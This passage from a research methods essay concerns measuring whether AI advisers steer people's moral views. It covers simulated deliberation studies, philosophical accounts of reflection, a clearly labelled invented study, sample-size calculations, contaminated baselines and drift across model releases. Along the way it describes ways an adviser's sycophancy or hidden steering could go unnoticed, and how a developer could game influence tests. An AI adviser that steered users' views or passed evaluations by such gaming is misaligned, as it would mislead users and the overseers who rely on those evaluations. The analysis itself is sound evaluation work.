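This comparison can become circular if the simulator used to estimate a person's reflective view shares the adviser's lean. Suppose Ruth would reach 44 alone and 46 after careful reflection, but the adviser takes her to 50. The adviser has steered her, because she ends up 4 points from her reflective view instead of the 2 she would have been without it. If a simulator with the same lean puts her reflective view at 51, she appears to be 1 point away with the adviser and 7 without it, so the steering looks like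 help. Using another company's model as the simulator reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since models from different companies can share a lean.

Two tests from September 2026 compared simulated reflection with real deliberation. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built simulated versions of the America in One Room participants from 13 characteristics, such as party, age, income and state. Five models answered survey questions in character, read balanced policy briefings and answered again. The table shows the change in hostility towards the opposing party on a 0–10 scale.

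| Participants | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real people | −0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

None of the models matched the real participants. GPT-5.1's simulated participants moved in the wrong direction, those of three other models moved five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek's barely moved. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, but its simulated participants still moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the participants simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party. A shift that large after reading unrelated articles doesn't come from reasoning about the information.

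Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the real participants also had a weekend of discussion while the simulated ones only read. Information alone tends to change people's views little, so the right answer for a simulated reader might be closer to zero than to −0.21. The results for DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 would then look somewhat better, and those for the other three models would look worse.

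In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, to simulate a deliberative poll held in South Korea in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated people from real participants' survey records. The simulated people stated a view, read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who took a side.

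| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After information | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction, while all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping. The simulations failed even though all the models could name the real outcome when asked directly. Telling the simulated people which side their real counterparts had first chosen brought the results closer to the panel's, but mostly because the simulated people took whichever side they were given.

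Another experiment by Jang and colleagues is directly relevant to circularity. They ran simulated debates on other policy questions, starting with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. On six of the seven questions, the groups reached nearly the same balance of opinion wherever they started, and that balance usually differed from the Korean public's. Opinions shifted in similar ways when the simulated people couldn't see each other's contributions. The final balance therefore seems to reflect the model's own tendencies more than the views of the people it was imitating.

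Simulated people are also too alike. In a separate survey experiment, two people simulated by GPT-6-sol with the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. Repeated simulations would therefore probably give too narrow a range for where Ruth would end up.

Both studies limited what the models could do. Jang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, and Wali and Tayyab mostly had the models reply with a single number. When they let Gemini reason step by step, it stopped moving in the wrong direction but still moved more than five times too far. The descriptions were also thin, and a model that knew Ruth's history might imitate her better. But more detail may not be enough. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a model told to be a poor woman doesn't become poor or vulnerable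 to eviction. If Ruth's reflection would draw on what it was like to grow up on a farm, the simulator has to guess what that was like.

For now, simulated reflection shouldn't count as an estimate of what a person would conclude unless it has first matched real deliberation on similar questions. Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small deliberative poll as a test before trusting a simulation. A safer use of the models, which Jang and colleagues also suggest, is to have them produce arguments and perspectives for real people to consider.

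### Whether there is one answer to estimate

The four methods could disagree because some are inaccurate, or because there is no single view Ruth would reach on reflection. In the second case, better measurement would not remove the disagreement.

The case for idealised judgement starts from ordinary mistakes. In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Railton uses this example to explain how people can be wrong about their own good without anyone imposing an outside standard on them. Similarly, Ruth can be wrong about meat by her own standards if her view depends on a false belief about hens.

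John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes how such reflection might go. Ruth moves back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising whichever she is less sure of until they fit together. For example, she may believe both that causing needless pain is wrong and that her grandmother did nothing wrong by serving a Sunday roast, and then find that she has to revise one of these beliefs. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium. It gives the reflection estimate a stopping point, where no further argument would change her mind. Rawls left open whether such a point exists and whether there is only one.

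David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that one person could ever be fully informed. Ruth would need to know what each possible life is like from the inside to know which is best for her, and some experiences rule out others. Someone who remembers many ways of living can't know what it is like to be an Amish person who has known only one. Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that taking in so much information could make Ruth a very different person, and asks why the actual Ruth should defer to that person. These objections have less force for a question about meat than for choosing a whole way of life, because learning a few facts about farming won't change Ruth that much. A year working in a slaughterhouse might, though, and it isn't obvious whether careful reflection should include one.

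In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He had leaned towards this view, but he thinks circularity and indeterminacy threaten it. An idealised Ruth who had read all of moral philosophy might reach a different conclusion from one who had spent years on a farm, or one who had discussed the question with everyone it affects. Ruth needs a standard for choosing between them, and she can't take it from her idealised self without first choosing which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith also worries that the view is too passive, because it treats Ruth's values as something to discover when she also has to decide who to be. He concludes that people can give the results of some idealisation processes more authority than others, but that no process has final authority.

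Even with the same arguments, the order can matter. Suppose that Ruth starts at 40, that a good argument against eating meat moves her 30% of the way to 100, and that a good argument in favour moves her 30% of the way to 0:

- Against, then in favour: 40 → 58 → 41
- In favour, then against: 40 → 28 → 50

She hears the same arguments in both cases, but her final views differ by 9 points. Repeating the arguments doesn't remove the difference if they keep the same force. Her view would eventually swing between about 41 and 59, depending on which argument she heard last.

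A defender of idealised judgement can reply that this is just a flaw in Ruth's reasoning. If she gave each argument a fixed weight and added the weights up, the order would make no difference. That reply works when arguments only provide evidence, but it works less well when an argument changes what she cares about, because this can change how much weight she gives to everything she hears afterwards. If she comes to see animals as fellow creatures before she hears about the pleasures of food, those pleasures may count for less than if she had heard about them first. The idea of careful reflection doesn't determine which she should hear first.

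In *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation*, Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman (2016) had people read arguments for and against compulsory voting and genetic engineering, and studied how the order affected the attitudes they formed. Their results suggest that people with low and high verbal ability responded differently, so even a fixed order may not affect all participants in the same way. Researchers running a deliberation can measure the effect of order by varying it at random and comparing the groups' final views. They shouldn't do this with simulated people, because the experiments by Jang and colleagues show that a model's own lean can bring it to the same endpoint from any starting position.

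### Reporting a range and paying for it

In practice, the researcher can estimate Ruth's reflective view in several defensible ways rather than look for a single number, report the range of estimates, and call the adviser's influence steering only if that verdict holds across the whole range. Checking the two ends is enough, because the change in Ruth's distance from the assumed reflective view either only rises or only falls as that view moves from one end to the other. If Ruth's final view falls inside the range, the influence can't be called steering, because that view may be the one she would have reached on reflection.

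With a wide range, however, almost any influence would pass the test. If careful reflection could take Ruth anywhere from 20 to 80, an adviser could move her a long way in either direction without being counted as steering her. A company that wants its adviser to pass also has a reason to keep adding procedures until one widens the range enough. The researcher should therefore fix the list of procedures before seeing the data and report each estimate separately, so that readers can see whether the range is wide only because of one unusual result.

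Real deliberation, repeated with different briefings and in different orders, should set most of the range, because it is the only one of the four procedures that observes people reflecting before the adviser has influenced them. The statistical prediction is a useful check when the knowledge questions suit the topic. Later endorsement is more useful as a warning sign, since widespread rejection after an honest explanation suggests that something went wrong, but widespread approval shows little. Simulation should not contribute to the range until it has passed a test against real people.

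A wide range also means that thoughtful people like Ruth could reasonably reach very different conclusions about the question, so there is little basis for saying that the adviser led her to the wrong one.

An adviser could also shift the views of millions of people without moving anyone outside their own range. Suppose each person could end up anywhere from 30 to 70 after careful reflection, and that reflection would spread people evenly across that range, with an average of 50. An adviser that leaves everyone close to 65 would not count as steering anyone under the individual test, but it would have raised the average by about 15 points and removed nearly all the disagreement. For a widely used adviser, the researcher should also compare the average and spread of people's views with those of a group that has deliberated.

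## A worked example: one shift measured against every control

This example uses a fictional study with invented results. Participants rate how much people today should sacrifice for those who will live centuries from now, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 (a very great deal). In *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) analysed real survey answers from 123,502 people in 34 countries about the obligation to sacrifice for future lives. They also cite experiments in which brief lessons on philosophical arguments about future generations changed people's ethical beliefs, so an adviser could plausibly change them too.

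In the invented study, participants rate the question, spend 15 minutes on it in one of five ways, drawn at random, and rate it again. The average shifts are:

- thinking alone: +1
- web search: +6
- talking to a member of an expert panel: +7
- talking to the same model as the adviser, told to lay out both sides: +9
- talking to the adviser under test: +10

The researchers also have a reflection estimate, mainly from a separate group that deliberated for several days. The estimated shift after careful reflection is +8, with a range from +4 to +12. The researchers set the margin at 3 points before collecting any data. For now, suppose the average shifts are exact, as if millions of people had taken part.

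### Five verdicts on one shift

| Baseline | Shift under the baseline | Adviser's shift minus the baseline's | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | +1 | 9 | Meaningful influence |
| Web search | +6 | 4 | Meaningful influence, just beyond the margin |
| Expert panel | +7 | 3 | Exactly at the margin |
| Same model, both sides | +9 | 1 | Negligible |
| Reflection estimate | +8 (+4 to +12) | 2 | Within the range, so no grounds for calling it steering |

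A critic of the adviser could quote the first row and the adviser's developer could quote the fourth, and both would be accurate. The fourth row leaves out any lean the adviser shares with the version told to lay out both sides, and that version itself moved people by 9 points.

The last row shows that the adviser's result is compatible with careful reflection. Whether the adviser helped depends on the alternative. If careful reflection would shift people by 8 points, the adviser's 10-point shift leaves them 2 points from their considered view, while the 1-point shift from thinking alone leaves them 7 points away, so the adviser has helped. The adviser does better than a control whenever the reflection estimate is closer to the adviser's shift than to the control's. For thinking alone, that means any estimate above 5.5, the midpoint between 1 and 10. If careful reflection would shift people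 by only 4 points, the adviser leaves them 6 points from their considered view and thinking alone leaves them 3 points away. The adviser therefore does better than thinking alone across most of the estimate's range, but not at the lower end.

When search is the baseline, the dividing line is at 8 points, the same as the reflection estimate. The adviser overshoots that estimate by 2 points, and search falls short of it by 2. The adviser's 4-point effect relative to search is large enough to matter, but it leaves people as far from their considered view as search does.

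### How the effects add up

As in Ruth's case, the AI adviser's effect compared with thinking alone (9) equals its effect compared with search (4) plus the effect of search compared with thinking alone (5).

The same 9 points also split into four steps. Going from thinking alone to search adds 5 points, going from search to the experts adds 1, going from the experts to the both-sides version adds 2, and going from that version to the adviser adds 1.

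Each of the last three steps is within the margin, but together they come to 4 points, which is beyond it. An organisation that replaced search with experts, then the experts with the both-sides version, then that version with the adviser could judge every switch negligible and still end up with a meaningful change.

Adding effects can also supply a comparison that a study didn't make. Researchers whose only control is search could take the 5-point difference between search and thinking alone from another study, provided that both studies asked the same question of similar people. The people need to be similar because, as Law and colleagues found, those who see themselves as better off feel more obliged to sacrifice for future lives. Adding a borrowed difference also increases uncertainty: if each difference has a margin of error of 2.1 points, their sum has one of about 3.0.

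Search moved people 5 points, but that doesn't mean 5 of the adviser's 9 points came from the same information, because the adviser may tell people quite different things from what they would have found by searching.

### Changing only the reflection estimate

The table shows how far each arm's average ends up from the view that people would reach on reflection. Only that view varies, and all five shifts stay the same.

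| Arm | Shift | Distance if reflection gives +2 | Distance if it gives +8 | Distance if it gives +18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | +1 | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Web search | +6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Expert panel | +7 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Same model, both sides | +9 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Adviser | +10 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

With an estimate of +2 and a range from −1 to +5, the adviser has overshot, taking people 8 points past the estimate and 5 points past the top of the range. Thinking alone would have left them closer to the true value, wherever in the range it lies, so the adviser has steered them. The comparison with the both-sides version doesn't show this, because that version also overshot the estimate, by 7 points, and the difference between the two is still 1 point.

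People's considered view is +18, with a range from +14 to +22. Those left to think alone end up furthest from it. The adviser brings people 9 points closer, but still leaves them 4 points below the bottom of the range.

The adviser's effect compared with thinking alone is 9 points in all three cases. Nothing in the five arms distinguishes the case in which the adviser steers people from the one in which it helps them most.

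Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried a comparison of this kind with real data. They took 65 proposals from four US deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, either about some of the proposals or, in the control group, about travel. When people discussed the proposals with a model, their average view tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, and to move most on the proposals where it had moved most in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern. The six models had much the same influence.

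This is encouraging evidence about direction but little evidence about size, because an adviser that moved people three times as far as deliberation did on every proposal would still correlate perfectly with the polls. A reflection estimate can also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out subjects such as immigration because the relevant information had changed since the polls.

### How many people the study needs

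A real study has far fewer than millions of participants, so its averages are uncertain. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and that people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8. (In earlier examples, 20 points was the standard deviation of the shifts, which vary less than the ratings do here.)

The first rating then predicts 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the second. The variance is 20² = 400, so 36% of it, or 144, remains unexplained, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 12. With n people in each arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

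12 × √(2/n).

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary by chance, so for an 80% probability of passing that threshold, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting 3 points equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

n = 2 × 144 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 3² ≈ 251 people per arm.

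*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula alongside those for two simpler analyses. Comparing average shifts without further adjustment for the first rating would take about 279 people per arm, and comparing only the second ratings would take about 698.

To show instead that a difference is smaller than 3 points, researchers usually run two one-sided tests, which *Equivalence Tests* explains. One tests whether the difference is significantly above −3, and the other whether it is significantly below +3. If each uses the 5% level, passing both is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between −3 and +3.

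Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, gives an approximate formula for the number of people. Each test needs 1.645 standard errors. If the true difference is zero, the study can fail on either side, so the 20% risk of failure divides into 10% on each, which adds 1.28:

n = 2 × 144 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 3² ≈ 274 people per arm.

If the true difference is 1, as it is between the adviser and the both-sides version, there are only 2 points of room on the upper side. Almost all the risk of failure is on that side, so the added term is 0.84:

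n = 2 × 144 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (3 − 1)² ≈ 445 people per arm.

If the true difference is 2, researchers need about 1,780 people per arm. If it is exactly 3, as it is for the expert panel, no sample is large enough. To fit the stricter 95% interval within the margin, they need about 336 people per arm if the true difference is zero and 565 if it is 1.

The verdicts in the first table therefore depended on the assumption of exact averages. With 251 people in each arm, and estimates that happened to equal the true effects, the researchers would report this:

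| Control | Effect | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict with a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | 9 | 6.9 to 11.1 | Yes | Meaningful influence |
| Web search | 4 | 1.9 to 6.1 | Yes | Undecided |
| Expert panel | 3 | 0.9 to 5.1 | Yes | Undecided |
| Same model, both sides | 1 | −1.1 to 3.1 | No | Undecided |

A study of conventional size settles only one of the four comparisons. The true effect compared with search exceeds the margin by only 1 point, so the researchers would need about 2,260 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds the margin.

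### Checking the assumptions

The figure of 251 depends on three assumptions, and real data suggest that two of them are optimistic. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on AI persuasion with 0–100 scales, ratings had standard deviations of 25.7 before the conversation and 27.1 after. Views about the distant future may vary even more. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked how many future generations deserve moral concern or a place in public decisions. On their 0–50 scale, the standard deviations ranged from 16 to 21, equivalent to 33 to 42 on a 0–100 scale.

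The correlation between first and later answers is also uncertain. Walters and colleagues found an average of 0.50 across 20 health trials, but the later answers came between a week and two years after the first, so a correlation within one session should be higher. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) assumed in its planning that other information about participants would explain half the variance in their final answers, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71.

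| Standard deviation | Correlation | People per arm to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 251 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 349 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 523 |
| 27 | 0.8 | 458 |
| 27 | 0.5 | 954 |

A pilot study with the real question and the real interval between ratings is the best way to choose a row.

The third assumption is the margin. The persuasion study that assumed a correlation of 0.71 was designed to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, or 3 points out of 20. The researchers aimed for 500 people per arm, partly to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect that size. They admit they had no scientific justification for choosing it.

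Medicine sometimes has a better basis for a margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin of 9 points on a 100-point scale for back pain, which is the change at which patients start to say they feel slightly better rather than the same. For AI advisers, researchers could similarly ask people how large a shift in their moral views they would want to be told about, though a widely used adviser may need a smaller margin.

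### What the averages hide

The 1-point difference between the adviser and the both-sides version could be the average of much larger effects in opposite directions. For example, half the participants might start below 50 and half above, and the both-sides version might shift each half by +9. If the adviser tends to agree with its users, it might shift the lower half by only +2 and the upper half by +18. Its average shift would still be +10, but compared with the both-sides version, its effect would be −7 on the lower half and +9 on the upper half.

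With 251 people per arm, the margin of error on the gap between those effects is about 4 points, so a gap of 16 points would be obvious. Detecting a gap of 3 points would take about 1,000 people per arm, roughly four times as many as detecting an overall effect of 3 points.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* contains a real example of effects that nearly cancel out when averaged. Before making a decision, such as how much money to give a stranger, people said which way they were leaning. Compared with having no conversation, talking to an ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning towards a higher number by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of those leaning lower by 0.103. If the two groups were equal in size, the average effect would be −0.005, even though the chatbot narrowed the gap between them by about a fifth.

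The direction of the change was surprising, because 82% of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted that a chatbot that favoured users' existing leanings would widen the gap. The ordinary chatbot did favour those leanings, but it also raised considerations on the other side. The version that the researchers told to boost people's confidence did not significantly change the gap.

Views can also converge without any change in the average. Imagine a second adviser that leaves the average at 50, the same as in its control group, but reduces the standard deviation of people's ratings from 20 to 14. With a correlation of 0.8 in both arms, the second ratings would look like this:

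| First rating | Average second rating, control | Average second rating, adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 33 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 74 | 67 |

The adviser has no effect on the average but removes about half the variance in people's views. Comparing ratings before and after would exaggerate the reduction, because the control column also shows regression to the mean. The researcher should therefore compare the spread of second ratings between the two arms. With 251 people in each, the ratio of the standard deviations would be 0.70, with an interval from about 0.62 to 0.79 if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve.

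An adviser may push some people up and others down when no measured characteristic distinguishes the two groups. Comparing subgroups then won't reveal the opposite effects, but the spread of scores can. An adviser that moved people 12 points up or down at random would raise the standard deviation from 20 to about 23.

Whether a change in the spread of people's views is good depends on how reflection would have changed it. In *DeliberationBench*, the standard deviation of views fell by 0.13 points on a 0–10 scale in the deliberative polls but rose by about 0.1 after conversations with AI models, even though average views moved in similar directions. The evidence for the rise is weak because it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group.

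Averaging the size of each person's change, regardless of direction, keeps opposite changes from cancelling out, but it also counts random variation in people's answers as change. In *DeliberationBench*, this average was 0.94 points on political questions and 1.30 on questions about AI, equivalent to 9 and 13 points on a 0–100 scale. In the invented study, an arm with no effect would still show an average change of about 10 points, so the measure is informative only when compared with the same measure for a control group.

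### Which arms to pay for

Costs vary widely between arms. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants earned about £12 an hour, elite debaters £30 and professional canvassers £140, before bonuses. At £12 an hour, a 25-minute session costs £5 per participant. Fifteen minutes with a canvasser adds £35.

The adviser arm should be larger than each control arm, because it takes part in every comparison. *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* reports that when several treatments share one control group, that group should be larger than each treatment group by a factor of about the square root of the number of treatments. The same rule applies when one adviser is compared with several controls, so with four controls the adviser arm should be twice as large as each control arm. The study then needs about 1,130 people to match the precision of five arms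 of 251, which would take 1,255.

Two sets of arms follow from these figures:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 303 people | 720 people |
| Thinking alone | 214 | 322 |
| Web search | 214 | 322 |
| Unrelated chat with an AI | – | 322 |
| Same model, both sides | – | 322 |
| Expert panel | – | 322 |
| Total | 731 | 2,330 |
| Payments | About £3,700 | About £23,000 |
| Reflection estimate | From an existing deliberative poll, if one covers the question | From a new group that deliberates, at extra cost |

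The small study has an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect compared with either control. The large one has an 80% chance of showing that an effect is within the margin if its true size is 1 point. Both calculations assume the standard deviation of 20 and the correlation of 0.8. Each study should recruit about 5% more people to allow for people leaving before the second rating.

If the decision is between the adviser and something other than search, such as the ethicist whom a hospital's patients now see, that alternative should replace search as the control. A researcher who can afford only two arms should keep the adviser and that control.

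The expert panel costs more than the other five arms together, and its margin of error depends on the number of experts as well as the number of participants. Suppose the effects of individual experts have a standard deviation of 4 points, about the same as among the ten ethicists in the example about eating meat. For a conclusion about experts in general, using only ten experts raises the margin of error from 1.6 points to 2.9, and adding participants could not bring it below 2.5. With 40 experts, it would be about 2.0.

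Testing several comparisons also raises the question of whether each should meet a stricter standard. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that a stricter standard should not be required when distinct treatments share a control group. Of the 97 trials reviewed in *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, 34 had sample sizes chosen to allow for multiple comparisons.

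The argument against adjusting for multiple comparisons also applies here if each control answers a separate question that the researcher named in advance. It doesn't apply if the researcher plans to claim that the adviser influences people whenever any one comparison is significant. With four comparisons, the simplest correction is to test each at the 1.25% level, which raises the required sample from 251 people per arm to about 357.

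If the budget falls between the two, the both-sides version is a sensible first addition, because it costs only £5 per person and shows how much the adviser's tuning matters. A deliberating group should usually come next, because it supplies the reflection estimate. The expert panel can wait unless the decision is about replacing experts.

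## How a chosen baseline fails, and how to check for it

A study designed with the right control can still end up comparing the adviser with a different baseline. People assigned to use a search engine may read answers written by AI, or hear the adviser's arguments from a friend. These failures can shrink or inflate the measured effect, so it helps to know the likely direction of each.

### AI in the control arm

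Contamination means that people in the control arm receive some of what the study is testing. Web search is now the control most exposed to this, because Google often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its links. Estimates of how often it does so vary widely. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found AI Overviews on 18% of searches in real browsing data from March 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives estimates of 43% and 48% for July 2026, from the analytics companies Similarweb and Semrush. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found AI Overviews for 97% of 499 English test queries.

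Much of the variation in whether people see an AI summary comes from their queries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 7.5% for queries about politics. It was 58.1% for queries of six or more words and 3.4% for two-word queries. Two people in the same search arm can therefore have different baselines. If Ruth types "is it wrong to eat meat", she will probably see an AI summary, but someone who types "meat ethics" probably won't.

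Let A be the average view after the adviser, B the average after search without AI, and C the average among people in the search arm who read an AI summary. If a share p of the search arm reads one, then

measured effect = (A − B) − p(C − B).

Search without AI would take Ruth to 48 and the adviser takes her to 50, a difference of 2 points. If 60% of people like her in the search arm read an AI summary that also takes them to 50, the measured effect falls to 0.8 points. If the summary takes them to 45 instead, the measured effect rises to 3.8. This contamination usually makes the adviser's influence look smaller, because AI systems often lean the same way, but can make it look larger when the two systems move people in different directions.

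An AI summary above search results also can't be treated as a weaker version of a chatbot. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers, and search links failed to do so in 18 of 120 pages of results. The AI summaries above the links failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories while Bing's failed on most, so the choice of search engine also changes the baseline.

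NPR's test was easier for the links than for the chatbots. It counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass, even if nobody would open it. In the browsing data from March 2025, people clicked a result on only 8% of pages with a summary and 15% of pages without one. The test also measured what the tools displayed, not what readers came to believe, and news hoaxes differ greatly from questions about the ethics of meat. The results are still a good reason not to treat "search" as a single condition.

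Whether AI summaries in search results count as contamination depends on the decision. The library's visitors will see them in ordinary use, so they belong in the library's control arm. A researcher who wants to compare AI with no AI should use a saved set of search results with the summaries removed. In both cases, the researcher should log which pages had a summary and how long people spent on it.

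### Experts who consult AI, and people who don't work alone

Human experts bring AI's influence into the control arm less visibly. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of US physicians in its survey use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, and that nearly 40% use it to summarise research and standards of care. That kind of use is the most likely to affect what they tell a patient. If Ruth's ethicist prepared for the appointment with a chatbot, comparing the adviser with the ethicist partly compares AI with AI, and misses any lean they share. A researcher can ask experts not to use AI during the study and record how they normally use it, but can't remove its earlier influence on their views.

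People who are supposed to think or write alone may use AI too. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones with 250 Americans in July and August 2025. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected that under 10% of participants from the recruitment platform Prolific and over 80% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used AI to help write their answers. However, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study with an alarming rate of answers that seemed to come from bots.

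When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. This is weak evidence that asking works, because the sample was small and AI use on Prolific was already low. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but lowered the quality of the answers. Xu and Malkin's method also misses anyone who reads a chatbot's opinion in another window and then types a number. That case matters most in a study of views, so researchers should log when people leave the page. They should also ask directly about AI use after the final rating, and promise that the answer won't affect payment.

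If contamination happens anyway, comparing people by what they actually did, rather than by the condition they were assigned to, gives up the randomisation. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 US physicians write treatment plans under three conditions: without AI, with a chatbot, and with any resource they liked. Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, although some in those conditions never used it. The gap was larger when the researchers compared plans by actual use, but the physicians had chosen for themselves whether to use AI.

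A safer correction keeps the random groups and divides the measured effect by the difference in use between them. Suppose the adviser's true effect compared with thinking alone is 6 points, everyone in the adviser arm uses it, and 30% of the control arm secretly consults the same system. The measured effect is 0.7 × 6, or 4.2 points, and dividing by 0.7 recovers the 6. This works only if the control participants who consulted the system got much the same advice as the adviser arm, and if assignment to an arm affects views only through use of the adviser. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using the uncorrected comparison as the main result and the corrected one as a check.

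### Ten small steps

A developer that compares each release only with the one before can pass every test while its adviser's influence keeps growing. Suppose the margin is 2 points, each new release moves people 1.5 points further than the last, and the estimates are exact:

| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 (within the margin) | +1.5 (within the margin) |
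| 2 | +1.5 (within the margin) | +3.0 (beyond it) |
| 5 | +1.5 (within the margin) | +7.5 (beyond it) |
| 10 | +1.5 (within the margin) | +15.0 (beyond it) |

If the original model would have left Ruth at 50, the tenth release leaves her at 65, even though every release passed its test. Releases can drift from the original even if their shifts don't all go in the same direction. If each release moved people 1.5 points in a random direction, the typical distance from the original after ten releases would be 1.5 × √10, or about 4.7 points.

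Because real estimates are uncertain, a developer that requires the whole interval to fit within the margin would seldom pass a release with a true difference of 1.5. The danger is greater if the developer only checks whether releases differ significantly. With 251 people per arm, as in the earlier example, that check would miss each of these changes about 70% of the time.

Shrinking the margin to 0.2 points, so that ten releases can't add up to more than 2 points, would take about 100 times as many participants per test. Comparing every release with a fixed reference model needs far fewer participants, and in the table it flags the second release. A fixed text, such as Google DeepMind's information cards, can also serve as the reference.

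A model can change while its name stays the same. Metaxa and Engler run a project that asks AI models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, the project recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. Refusals returned to normal a week later, and Metaxa and Engler can't say what caused the rise. Such changes could come from the model, its standing instructions or the filters around it, and companies don't always announce them. A reference model should therefore be one whose weights, instructions and surrounding software the researcher holds. Its facts will still go out of date and people will get used to better systems, so some of the difference between it and a new release will reflect general quality.

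Models can also change during a study. During data collection for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and the researchers offered it to participants to keep conditions realistic. They found no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants used it. Researchers studying influence should keep the model version constant or compare people only with others who took part in the same weeks.

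The alternatives change too, sometimes because of the study. After NPR shared the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, so anyone repeating the test would find a different baseline. Search is also becoming a less common alternative. *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* (Southern, 2026) reports research linking wider access to ChatGPT with less use of search engines. A library that measured its visitors' alternative two years ago should measure it again.

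Another remedy is to archive people's views from before they had an adviser. If people like Ruth averaged 40 before they had access and 58 several years later, the archive shows an 18-point change that no comparison between consecutive releases would show. News, food prices and a new generation of voters may account for most of that change, so the archive is most useful alongside a group that got access later.

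### When arguments travel

The formula for an adviser's effect assumes that Ruth's view depends on her own assignment and nobody else's. If she is in the control arm but her colleagues use the adviser, she may hear its arguments from them over lunch.

Suppose that people whom the adviser never reaches would average 44, that its users average 50, and that non-users pick up arguments in proportion to how many people around them use it, up to 80% of the full 6 points:

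| Share of the community using the adviser | Shift among non-users | Measured effect (users minus non-users) | Average shift across the whole community |
|---|---|---|---|
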